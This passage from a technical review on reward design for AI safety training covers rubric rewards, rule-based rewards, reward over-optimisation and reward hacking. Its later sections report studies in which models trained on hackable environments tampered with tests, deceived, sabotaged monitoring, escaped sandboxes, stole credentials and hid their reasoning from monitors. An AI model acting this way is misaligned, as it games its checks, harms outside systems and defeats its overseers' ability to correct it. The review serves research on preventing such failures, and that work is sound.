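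Before any training, the researchers checked what the reward encouraged by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the weighted-mean reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

A product has the opposite weakness. If a response breaks two rules, fixing one leaves the reward at zero, so the reward is flat in the same way as the 0-1 loss. For AI agents, a baseline in *RUBAS* (2026) multiplies yes/no scores, so an agent given a harmful request gets zero reward unless it both refuses and uses no tools. As a compromise, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two of them, and otherwise uses a weighted sum.

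*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. Suppose a grader gives 0.9 when a response follows one rule and 0.1 when it doesn't, but gives 0.6 or 0.5 for another rule. Even if the grader is right about both rules every time, the first moves the reward eight times as far. A plain sum also ignores dependencies among criteria, the subject of *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026). For example, it can credit a response for listing the side effects of a drug that the response should never have recommended.

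### When every answer gets the same verdict

Most of the rubric studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each response gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is set to zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing. *ThinkPrior* (2026) gives the probability of such a silent group. When each response passes with probability $p$, it is

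$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With eight responses, the chance that all pass or all fail is 0.8% at $p = 0.5$ but 92% at $p = 0.01$ or $p = 0.99$. At $p = 0.01$, training stalls because the model almost never writes a response worth reinforcing. At $p = 0.99$, the lack of signal is less serious because most groups contain nothing to correct, but only one group in 13 has a failure to learn from. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the strength of the signal also varies, in proportion to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ when $k$ of the $G$ responses pass. This expression equals 0.5 for an even split and 0.33 for one failure in eight.

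Partial credit restores the training signal. Suppose a policy has ten rules and a model keeps each one half the time, independently. Full compliance then occurs once in 1,024 responses, so a pass/fail reward gives no signal in 99% of groups of eight responses. If the reward is the share of rules kept, all eight responses tie only about once in 50,000 groups. But the model now learns to keep more rules, which is a stand-in for keeping all of them. Such rewards can also overfit to particular learning algorithms and their settings, as hand-designed rewards did in experiments by Booth and colleagues.

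Partial credit also eventually stops distinguishing between many responses. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight responses in 41.2% of groups received full marks after 600 steps of rubric training. Some responses had gained credit by claiming to be correct.

Even when the rewards differ, the difference may be noise. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a group with rewards of 0.80 and 0.82 produces the same advantages as one with 0 and 1. If the grader would score the same response 0.80 on one reading and 0.82 on another, the model gets a full-strength update from grader noise. *RAR^2* (2026) therefore separates stable differences between responses from the grader's inconsistency on a single response.

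### Rule-Based Rewards

OpenAI published an early safety system of this kind in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). One motive was that annotators fill gaps in their instructions with their own habits. For example, some had preferred responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. The researchers instead specified which requests called for a brief refusal, an empathetic refusal or an answer, and broke each type of response into yes/no propositions.

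A language model judged each proposition, and its probability of answering "yes" became a feature $\phi_i$. Further features multiplied these probabilities to estimate whether a response was ideal, less good or unacceptable. The total reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ was

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ came from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The researchers fitted the weights with a hinge loss, so that the total reward ranked a better response at least 1 above a worse one. They used about 6,700 prompts with four synthetic responses each. People labelled only 518 responses, which served to tune the grader's instructions.

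These are the results of the human evaluation:

| Safety training | Responses without disallowed content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The paper's main comparison is an F1 score that combines the two columns and gives equal weight to both errors. The rules scored 97.1 and the human data 91.7. A developer who considers a harmful answer far worse than a needless refusal might prefer the human data, which also did better on unsafe prompts from WildChat, where 99.8% of responses had no disallowed content, compared with 96.0% for the rules. The human-data model was a second attempt. The first refused every acceptable request in the test because its data contained too few examples of refusals ranked as bad.

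Accuracy on the labelled propositions rose from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest. Models trained with larger graders refused fewer acceptable requests, while their safety stayed about constant.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

In a sum, enough helpfulness can outweigh a broken rule. The safe-completions method that OpenAI used for GPT-5 multiplies instead. Yuan and colleagues define the reward as

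$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $s$ is the safety score and $h$ is a helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation has $s = 0$ and earns nothing. The model can earn $h$ by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives. Training therefore no longer asks whether the model made the right choice between refusing and complying. It grades whatever the model wrote.

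Between the extremes, the formula can still favour a response with a minor violation over a fully compliant one. A complete answer with a minor violation might have $h = 1$ and $s = 0.8$, for a reward of 0.8, while a partial answer with no violation might have $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.6. A strict rule that rewarded only fully compliant responses would favour the partial answer. How often the formula and the strict rule disagree in this way depends on how harshly the grader scores minor violations.

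The best-controlled evidence comes from two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe responses.

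GPT-5 did better than o3 by similar or larger margins, though the two models differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, which the researchers attribute to low-severity violations. A penalty graded by severity would be expected to produce fewer severe violations and a few more mild ones.

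OpenAI also changed the criterion in its policy on illicit behaviour from whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing to whether the response would materially help someone do harm. Some of GPT-5's gain in helpfulness may come from this change. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more conservative. It keeps the same boundary between refusing and answering but makes the refusals explanatory and constructive.

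### Training on the text of the policy

In the systems above, only the grader needs to see the policy. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the policy to the model as well:

1. A reasoning model receives a prompt together with the relevant policy text, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A grader that can read the policy filters out poor examples.
3. Developers delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
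4. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward from a grader that can read the policy.

Safe-completions builds on the same stages. These still use stand-ins, with cross-entropy on supplied text in step 3 and a learned grader in step 4. But the model can apply a rule to a case that no training example covers. OpenAI reported that its o1 model did better than GPT-4o at refusing disguised harmful requests and answering the harmless prompts in XSTest.

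Later work with open models found limits to this approach. *STAR-1* (2025) introduced policies for eight categories of harm and paired them with about 41,000 instructions. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used this collection to train six small models on the reasoning of larger ones. The small models learned to reason about safety but kept some of their earlier unsafe behaviour. For many prompts to which a model had given one unsafe response, more than half of eight new responses were safe.

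Among eight responses, the unsafe ones tended to have internal representations closer to the original model's. Picking the response furthest from the original cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three test sets, but scores fell by 8% in mathematics and 11% in general knowledge.

More policy text can also make things worse. In an example from *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), Llama 3 8B refused a harmful request when it answered directly, but when given a detailed safety code to reason about, it made several mistakes and did not refuse. It refused again when given a simple code and some example cases. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) criticises the supervised stage for giving the rule text the same importance as the analysis that follows.

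The text of a specification may matter most where the training examples leave room for interpretation. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that discuss a written specification, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

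### The case for a strict verdict, and its cost

A pass/fail grade avoids the trade that $h \cdot s$ allows, because the reward changes only when the verdict changes. If the grader is always right, the expected reward is exactly the share of compliant responses, with no smoothing error.

The training signal then depends on the grader's accuracy, and strict formulas make its mistakes matter more. If the grader misjudges each rule independently 5% of the time, a response that follows all ten rules gets full marks under a product only about 60% of the time, while the mean of its ten grades is still 0.95 on average. Random errors like these mostly slow training down. Consistent errors are worse because the model can learn to produce whatever the grader wrongly accepts.

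In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured reward hacking by training Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science rubrics. They used either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked both against three leading models. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria that the grader had newly credited but all three leading models judged unmet.

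| Grader in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak grader had wrongly given credit in only 10% of its medical judgements and 20% of its science judgements. The error rate on a model's ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to the errors that training will reward. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part requirement, implied something without stating it, or covered a related topic instead of the required one.

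### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

An accurate grader can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. After medical training with the strong grader, the three reference models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated.

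*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that during training, the training grader's score for Qwen3 8B on medical test questions climbed to 72%, while a stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% after 240 of 600 steps and then declined. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Ignoring a random half of the criteria at each step raised the stronger grader's average score late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) reports that particular aspects of quality can also decline steadily while the overall rubric reward rises.

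*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines how much of the damage comes from adding up the grades. The study trained Qwen3 4B on medical rubrics and tested it for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clearly stated.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
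|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Grouped criteria with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

In the last row, a group of criteria counts only if all of them hold and the answer has no disqualifying fault, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while cutting the length of answers by 42% recovered almost none. The formula is therefore part of the cause. But these results don't show that strict grouping in particular is needed, because asking the grader for one overall score on the whole list recovered slightly more, nearly 40%. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had earlier compared such overall scores with weighted sums. Every version still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness.

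Rubric training doesn't always make answers worse. The next table shows how often two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model to one trained on a weighted sum.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges rated medical answers worse after training and writing better. They disagreed almost completely on science, so whether training helped there depends on the judge. These studies are about answer quality, not refusals, but a safety policy that mostly lists required elements would create the same incentive.

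### Rules that a program can check

For some rules, a program can replace the grader. Rules such as "use at least five numbers" or "answer in lower case" can be tested exactly, which removes both smoothing and grader error. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, used GRPO to train models on such instructions. They tested the models on IFEval, whose 25 types of rule were also in the training data, and on IFBench, which has 58 types that were not.

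| Tülu 3 8B | Familiar rules (IFEval) | Unseen rules (IFBench) | General answers (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Program-checked reward | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| With a reward model added | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Compliance carried over to new rules, but the model still broke more than half of them. (The paper's introduction gives 45.9 for unseen rules, but in the detailed results that score is for a different model.) GRPO's advantage over DPO was also mostly on familiar rules. With the same prompts and checks, GRPO scored 89.7 to DPO's 79.7 on IFEval, but only 30.6 to 29.3 on IFBench.

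After training, GPT-4.1 gave the responses lower ratings for how well they did the underlying task, which the program didn't check. In one case, the model answered a problem about a flower shop's profits by simply repeating the words it had been told to include. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore added a reward model. Responses that passed the program's check gained 1 if the reward model scored them above a threshold and lost 0.5 otherwise. This restored most of the general quality but eliminated about three quarters of the improvement on unseen rules.

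*VerIF* (2025) uses code to check rules such as length and a language model to check rules about content and style. Its full version scored 84.5% on IFEval, compared with 76.2% without the code and 74.7% without the language model. For safety, code can check whether a refusal is one sentence long or whether an agent called a forbidden tool, but not whether the refusal was warranted.

### Logic as a loss function

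Another approach is to turn the rules into a formula with a usable gradient and train on it directly. Fuzzy logic replaces "and" with an operation on numbers between 0 and 1, such as the minimum or the product. Semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a network's yes/no outputs satisfy the rule, assuming the outputs are independent.

Consider the rule "if the request is harmful, refuse". Let $q$ be the model's probability that the request is harmful and $r$ its probability of refusing. The only violation is a harmful request that the model answers, so the loss is

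$$L = -\log\big(1 - q(1-r)\big).$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $r = 0.2$, the probability of satisfying the rule is 0.28. Raising $r$ increases it at a rate of 0.9, and lowering $q$ increases it at a rate of 0.8. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the loss almost as easily by making the model classify the request as harmless (lowering $q$) as by making it refuse (raising $r$). Developers could prevent this by taking $q$ from a separate, frozen classifier, but then the result depends on that classifier.

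Semantic loss also only encourages consistency with the rules. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) uses it on logic puzzles and similar tasks, and consistency on the hardest tasks stayed between 0.21 and 0.42, where 1 is perfect. The loss improved accuracy on sudoku but hardly changed average accuracy. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that ordinary likelihood training already imposes the most informative constraints possible, so replacing them with weaker logical constraints may not give a stronger signal.

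Researchers have fine-tuned language models with such losses for other purposes, including causal reasoning in *On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning* (2026), but no published safety training for language models seems to use semantic loss or fuzzy logic as its objective. A related method, in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025), learns flat boundaries around the safe region of a model's internal states and adjusts the output when the model leaves that region. Mu and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of their propositions much as fuzzy logic would, but inside the reward, so no gradient passed from the formula to the model.

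## What happens to the gap when the stand-in is optimised hard?

Training a model against a reward model's score usually improves its behaviour at first. With more training, the score can keep rising while the behaviour gets worse, because optimisation moves probability towards answers the reward model overrates. A reward model can be accurate on its test data and still fail this way if the answers it overrates are too rare to appear there.

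### How training finds a rare mistake

Suppose the reference model gives one particular harmful answer with probability 0.001. The reward model wrongly scores that answer 1 above all the others, which are harmless and have equal scores. By the formula given earlier for the best policy under the KL penalty, each answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so the overrated answer's share of the outputs is

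$$\frac{0.001\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.001\,e^{1/\beta} + 0.999}.$$

This is 13% at $\beta = 0.2$ and 96% at $\beta = 0.1$. The answer would appear in about one in 500 test pairs sampled from the reference model, so a reward model that ranked every other pair correctly would be 99.8% accurate. Evaluations of reward models therefore often separate accuracy on a fixed test set from the performance of policies trained on the scores, a distinction that *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) traces to several earlier studies.

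The same pressure removes harmful answers that the reward model scores correctly. Suppose another 10% of the reference model's outputs are harmful answers that score 1 lower than the harmless ones.

| Penalty β | Average score | Harmful share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −0.10 | 10.1% |
| 1 | −0.04 | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | −0.01 | 2.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 3.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 14.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 96.1% |

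The average score rises in every row. The harmful share first falls to about 2%, while training mostly suppresses the correctly scored answers, then rises as the overrated answer replaces the others.

### Low test error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch. A policy's regret is the true reward it gives up, as a share of the range between the best and worst attainable averages:

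$$\text{Reg}(\pi) = \frac{J_{\max} - J(\pi)}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's average true reward. A mismatch means that the reward model has a low average error on its data, but a policy optimised for it has high regret. In the single-answer example, let the overrated answer's true score be 1 below the others. The average error is then only 0.002, but the regret at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.96.

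Their positive theorem guarantees low regret if the data distribution covers every possible answer and the average error is low enough. For a single prompt, suppose the true scores are scaled to a range of 1, every answer has a probability of at least $p$ in the data, and the average error is $\varepsilon$. The errors on any two answers then add up to at most $\varepsilon/p$, so the true score of the answer the stand-in ranks highest is at most $\varepsilon/p$ below that of the best answer.

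With $p = 0.001$, an average error of 0.0001 keeps the regret below 10%. This requirement can't realistically be met for real text. If each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so the same guarantee would need an average error of about $10^{-31}$.

The negative theorem shows that, for any average error $\varepsilon$ above zero, some realistic data distributions still permit high regret. If a bad answer has a probability below $\varepsilon$ in the data, a reward model can give it the top score, score everything else correctly and keep its average error within $\varepsilon$. Collecting different data doesn't necessarily help, because if a prompt has 1,000 harmful answers, at least one of them must have a probability of 0.001 or less. The theorem doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a reward model.

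Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems persist with a KL penalty. For the overrated answer to reach 96% at $\beta = 0.2$, its score must be 2 above the others instead of 1. If it were a thousand times rarer, it would need a score 3.4 above the others but would contribute about 700 times less to the average error. Making an overrated answer rarer therefore reduces its contribution to the average error much faster than it raises the score needed for the policy to favour it.

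A penalty is more useful if the scores have a limited range. When the highest and lowest possible scores differ by at most $B$, the best policy makes any answer, or group of answers, at most $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely as before. With $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, this factor is 148. Harmful answers that start with a combined probability of one in a million then stay below 0.015%, but if they start at 1%, the limit is above 100% and rules nothing out.

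Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between a policy's average learned reward and its average true reward:

$$\text{difference} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{data}}}\right)^{2}\right]} \times \text{root mean squared error on the data}.$$

The first factor measures how far the policy has moved from the reward model's training data. The full version also accounts for changes in the prompts. In the single-answer example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises this factor from 4.2 to 30 and the bound from 0.26 to 1.91. The actual differences are almost the same. The KL penalty cancels out of the difference, so it helps only by keeping the first factor small.

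### Measured over-optimisation

Measuring the true reward throughout training would take a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train and validate smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3-series policies against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

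Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score, measured from its starting value, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and data. By these formulas, best-of-$n$ loses all its gains at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

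Larger reward models and more labels gave higher gold scores that declined less, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation and peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty raised the learned score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so its effect resembled stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

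Ordinary noise can't explain the decline. If the learned score equals the true score $X$ plus independent normal noise $Z$, the expected true score rises by $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ for each unit of learned score. The expected true score therefore rises more slowly than the learned score, but it never falls. A decline requires another kind of error, such as a rare answer whose learned score is far too high.

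Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits results from DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. They model true scores as independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$ and prove that the gain over the reference model is at most

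$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a new prompt. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the labels from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Five hundred times as many labels therefore buy about 37% more. In this model the ideal reward model gives an average score to any response it knows nothing about, so its policy levels off instead of getting worse.

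They tested the prediction with a 70B gold model and Qwen3 reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, and one in $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The pattern held when a third of the labels were randomly changed. These experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train new policies. Like the two earlier studies, they used general preferences, so the curves don't show where the peak falls for refusals or harmful content.

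### Why the true reward turns around

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. A simple case has one prompt and three possible answers.

| Answer | Learned score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The probabilities start equal and change in the direction that raises the average learned score fastest. The probabilities of A and B both rise until C's reaches zero, which leaves A at 56% and B at 44%. By then the true average has risen from 0.40 to 0.56. After that, the learned average can rise only if probability moves from B to A. As A goes to 100%, the learned average rises from 0.91 to 1 and the true average falls from 0.56 to 0.20.

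In general, the attainable policies form a shape with flat faces. Optimisation changes direction whenever it reaches a face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. A drop is more likely when the learned and true rewards point in very different directions.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments such as grid worlds. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

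They also derived a stopping rule for a developer who knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$. The rule stops training when the learned reward gained per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times the steepest possible rate. In the three-answer case $\theta$ is 60°, so the threshold is 87% of the steepest rate. The rate is 100% until C disappears and 19% afterwards, so training stops at that point.

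The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It also needs a reliable limit on $\theta$, which a developer can estimate only with some access to the true reward, for instance through expert judgement.

### When more optimisation closes the gap

More optimisation helps as long as it mainly removes answers that the reward model correctly scores as bad. If the highest-scored answers are also acceptable under the criterion, training can continue indefinitely without this kind of failure, even if the reward model ranks many of the worse answers incorrectly. Exact checks come closest to meeting this condition, but the instruction-following experiments showed that quality can still fall in ways the program doesn't check.

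The gap can also close late in training. In one case, DPO corrected many wrong rankings only once the model was overfitting. The win rate was falling by then, so this counts as progress if the criterion is ranking accuracy, but not if it is win rate.

### What the mitigations achieve

A developer can train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares combining the models' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty on the variance. The table applies these methods to the answer with a reference probability of 0.001, at $\beta = 0.1$. Each of five reward models scores this answer either 1 point higher than the other answers or the same as them, and the variance has a weight of 1.

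| Models that overrate the answer | Mean | Mean minus variance | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 0.7% | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| Three of five | 29% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| All five | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Using the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models gives full protection as long as one model is right. No way of combining scores helps with a mistake that all the models share, which is likely if they learned from the same wrong labels. Ensembles also need more memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tries to avoid this by estimating uncertainty from a single reward model.

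Fresh labels work differently, because optimisation makes the mistakes appear more often. At $\beta = 0.2$, 1,000 new responses would contain the overrated answer about 130 times, compared with once before training. Annotators can then mark it as harmful, and the next reward model can learn from those labels. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last.

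Another option is the $\chi^2$ divergence, which penalises rare answers more heavily than the KL divergence does because it averages squared probability ratios. When the overrated answer goes from 13% to 96% of outputs, the KL divergence grows 13-fold and the $\chi^2$ divergence 55-fold. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that a penalty of this kind guarantees an improvement in true reward. In the paper's test environments, this penalty often beat a KL penalty.

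The proof assumes a known correlation $r$ between the learned and true rewards on the reference policy's behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the penalty's weight as the learned reward's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5. Here too, estimating $r$ requires some measurements of the true reward.

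### When exploiting a reward changes other behaviour

A flawed reward can also affect behaviour in situations where it was never applied. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins. During training, such mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, and some of the text containing them became training data for later models. The effect was mostly harmless, unlike that of the 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

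Coding tasks offer a more serious test, because a model can earn the reward by tampering with the tests instead of solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) taught a model about several hacks, through synthetic documents or its prompt. They then trained it on production coding tasks where the hacks worked, and tested it on unrelated tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute review by Rogero (2026), reports that the model became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Later training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

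The result has been only partly reproducible. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the design at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. All four learned to hack when their prompts described the hacks, even though the prompts told them not to use them. Misbehaviour beyond hacking was inconsistent. In the most misaligned models trained on documents alone, the rate averaged about 13% across tests, but most of the increase came from one test, in which a model could frame a colleague and the rate reached 65%. In two models, training on the documents raised misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, so hacking can't fully explain it.

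In these experiments, models trained with a KL penalty still hacked, but the penalty unexpectedly caused their written reasoning to include claims of solving the problem honestly more often.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, left out the documents and let Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B discover hacks in a wider range of coding tasks. Both models learned to hack, and to some extent did so in unfamiliar tasks, but neither showed a clear increase in broader misbehaviour. Supervised training on bad examples did produce broader misbehaviour, so the models aren't immune to it. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their models learned a collection of tricks instead of a general disposition, and acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have changed the result.

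The most severe behaviour comes from a larger experiment at Anthropic. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. Before this training, the model never launched an unauthorised attack.

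Where no grader was evident, the trained model appeared aligned, so its misbehaviour seems to have depended on an opportunity to earn reward. The Anthropic team deliberately kept the faulty environments, so the experiment is evidence of what heavy exposure can do, but not of how often it happens in normal training. They tentatively suggest that reward hacking was a cause of real incidents in 2026, such as the July attack in which OpenAI models broke into the model repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.

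*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence that models come to favour the grader over the people it stands in for. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grader would reward, then put these in conflict. According to Rogero's summary, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on.

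Fixing the faulty environments removes the cause, but developers can rarely find every fault. They can also use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is allowed, so that a hack no longer means disobeying instructions. This reduced the wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's 2025 experiments. In Anthropic's research on the method, however, longer training sometimes weakened it, and it was hard to predict which prompts would work.

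Developers can also monitor the model's written reasoning for signs of hacking. But if they add the monitor's verdict to the reward, the verdict becomes another stand-in. Rogero reports that models can then learn to hide their reasoning while still hacking.

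## Which tests reveal the gap before release?

The most informative tests take responses the model has just written and compare the stand-in with a verdict that was not used in training. Developers can run these tests only once training has begun. They can check the data and the reward model earlier and with less effort, but those checks only roughly predict how the trained model will behave.

### Reading the preference data

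Preference labels can contradict the criterion before any training takes place. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, describe a way to find such labels without guessing in advance what to look for:

1. Convert both responses in each pair into vectors that represent their meaning, and subtract one vector from the other.
2. Train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct each difference from a few of 32 learned features.
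3. Give a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, ask it to describe the difference in words, and check the description on other pairs.
4. Estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning the comparison, holding length constant.

Refusing lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points in votes from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains on contradictory labels. Relabelling the harmful LMArena examples improved safety on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

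The features captured about two thirds of what an ordinary reward model could learn from the labels, so the method misses some preferences. It also finds only differences between the two responses in a pair. If both are refusals, it would find no preference against refusing, although DPO on such pairs made Llama 3 8B refuse less. The CHES score is a better check for that problem.

### Does a reward model's benchmark score predict the outcome?

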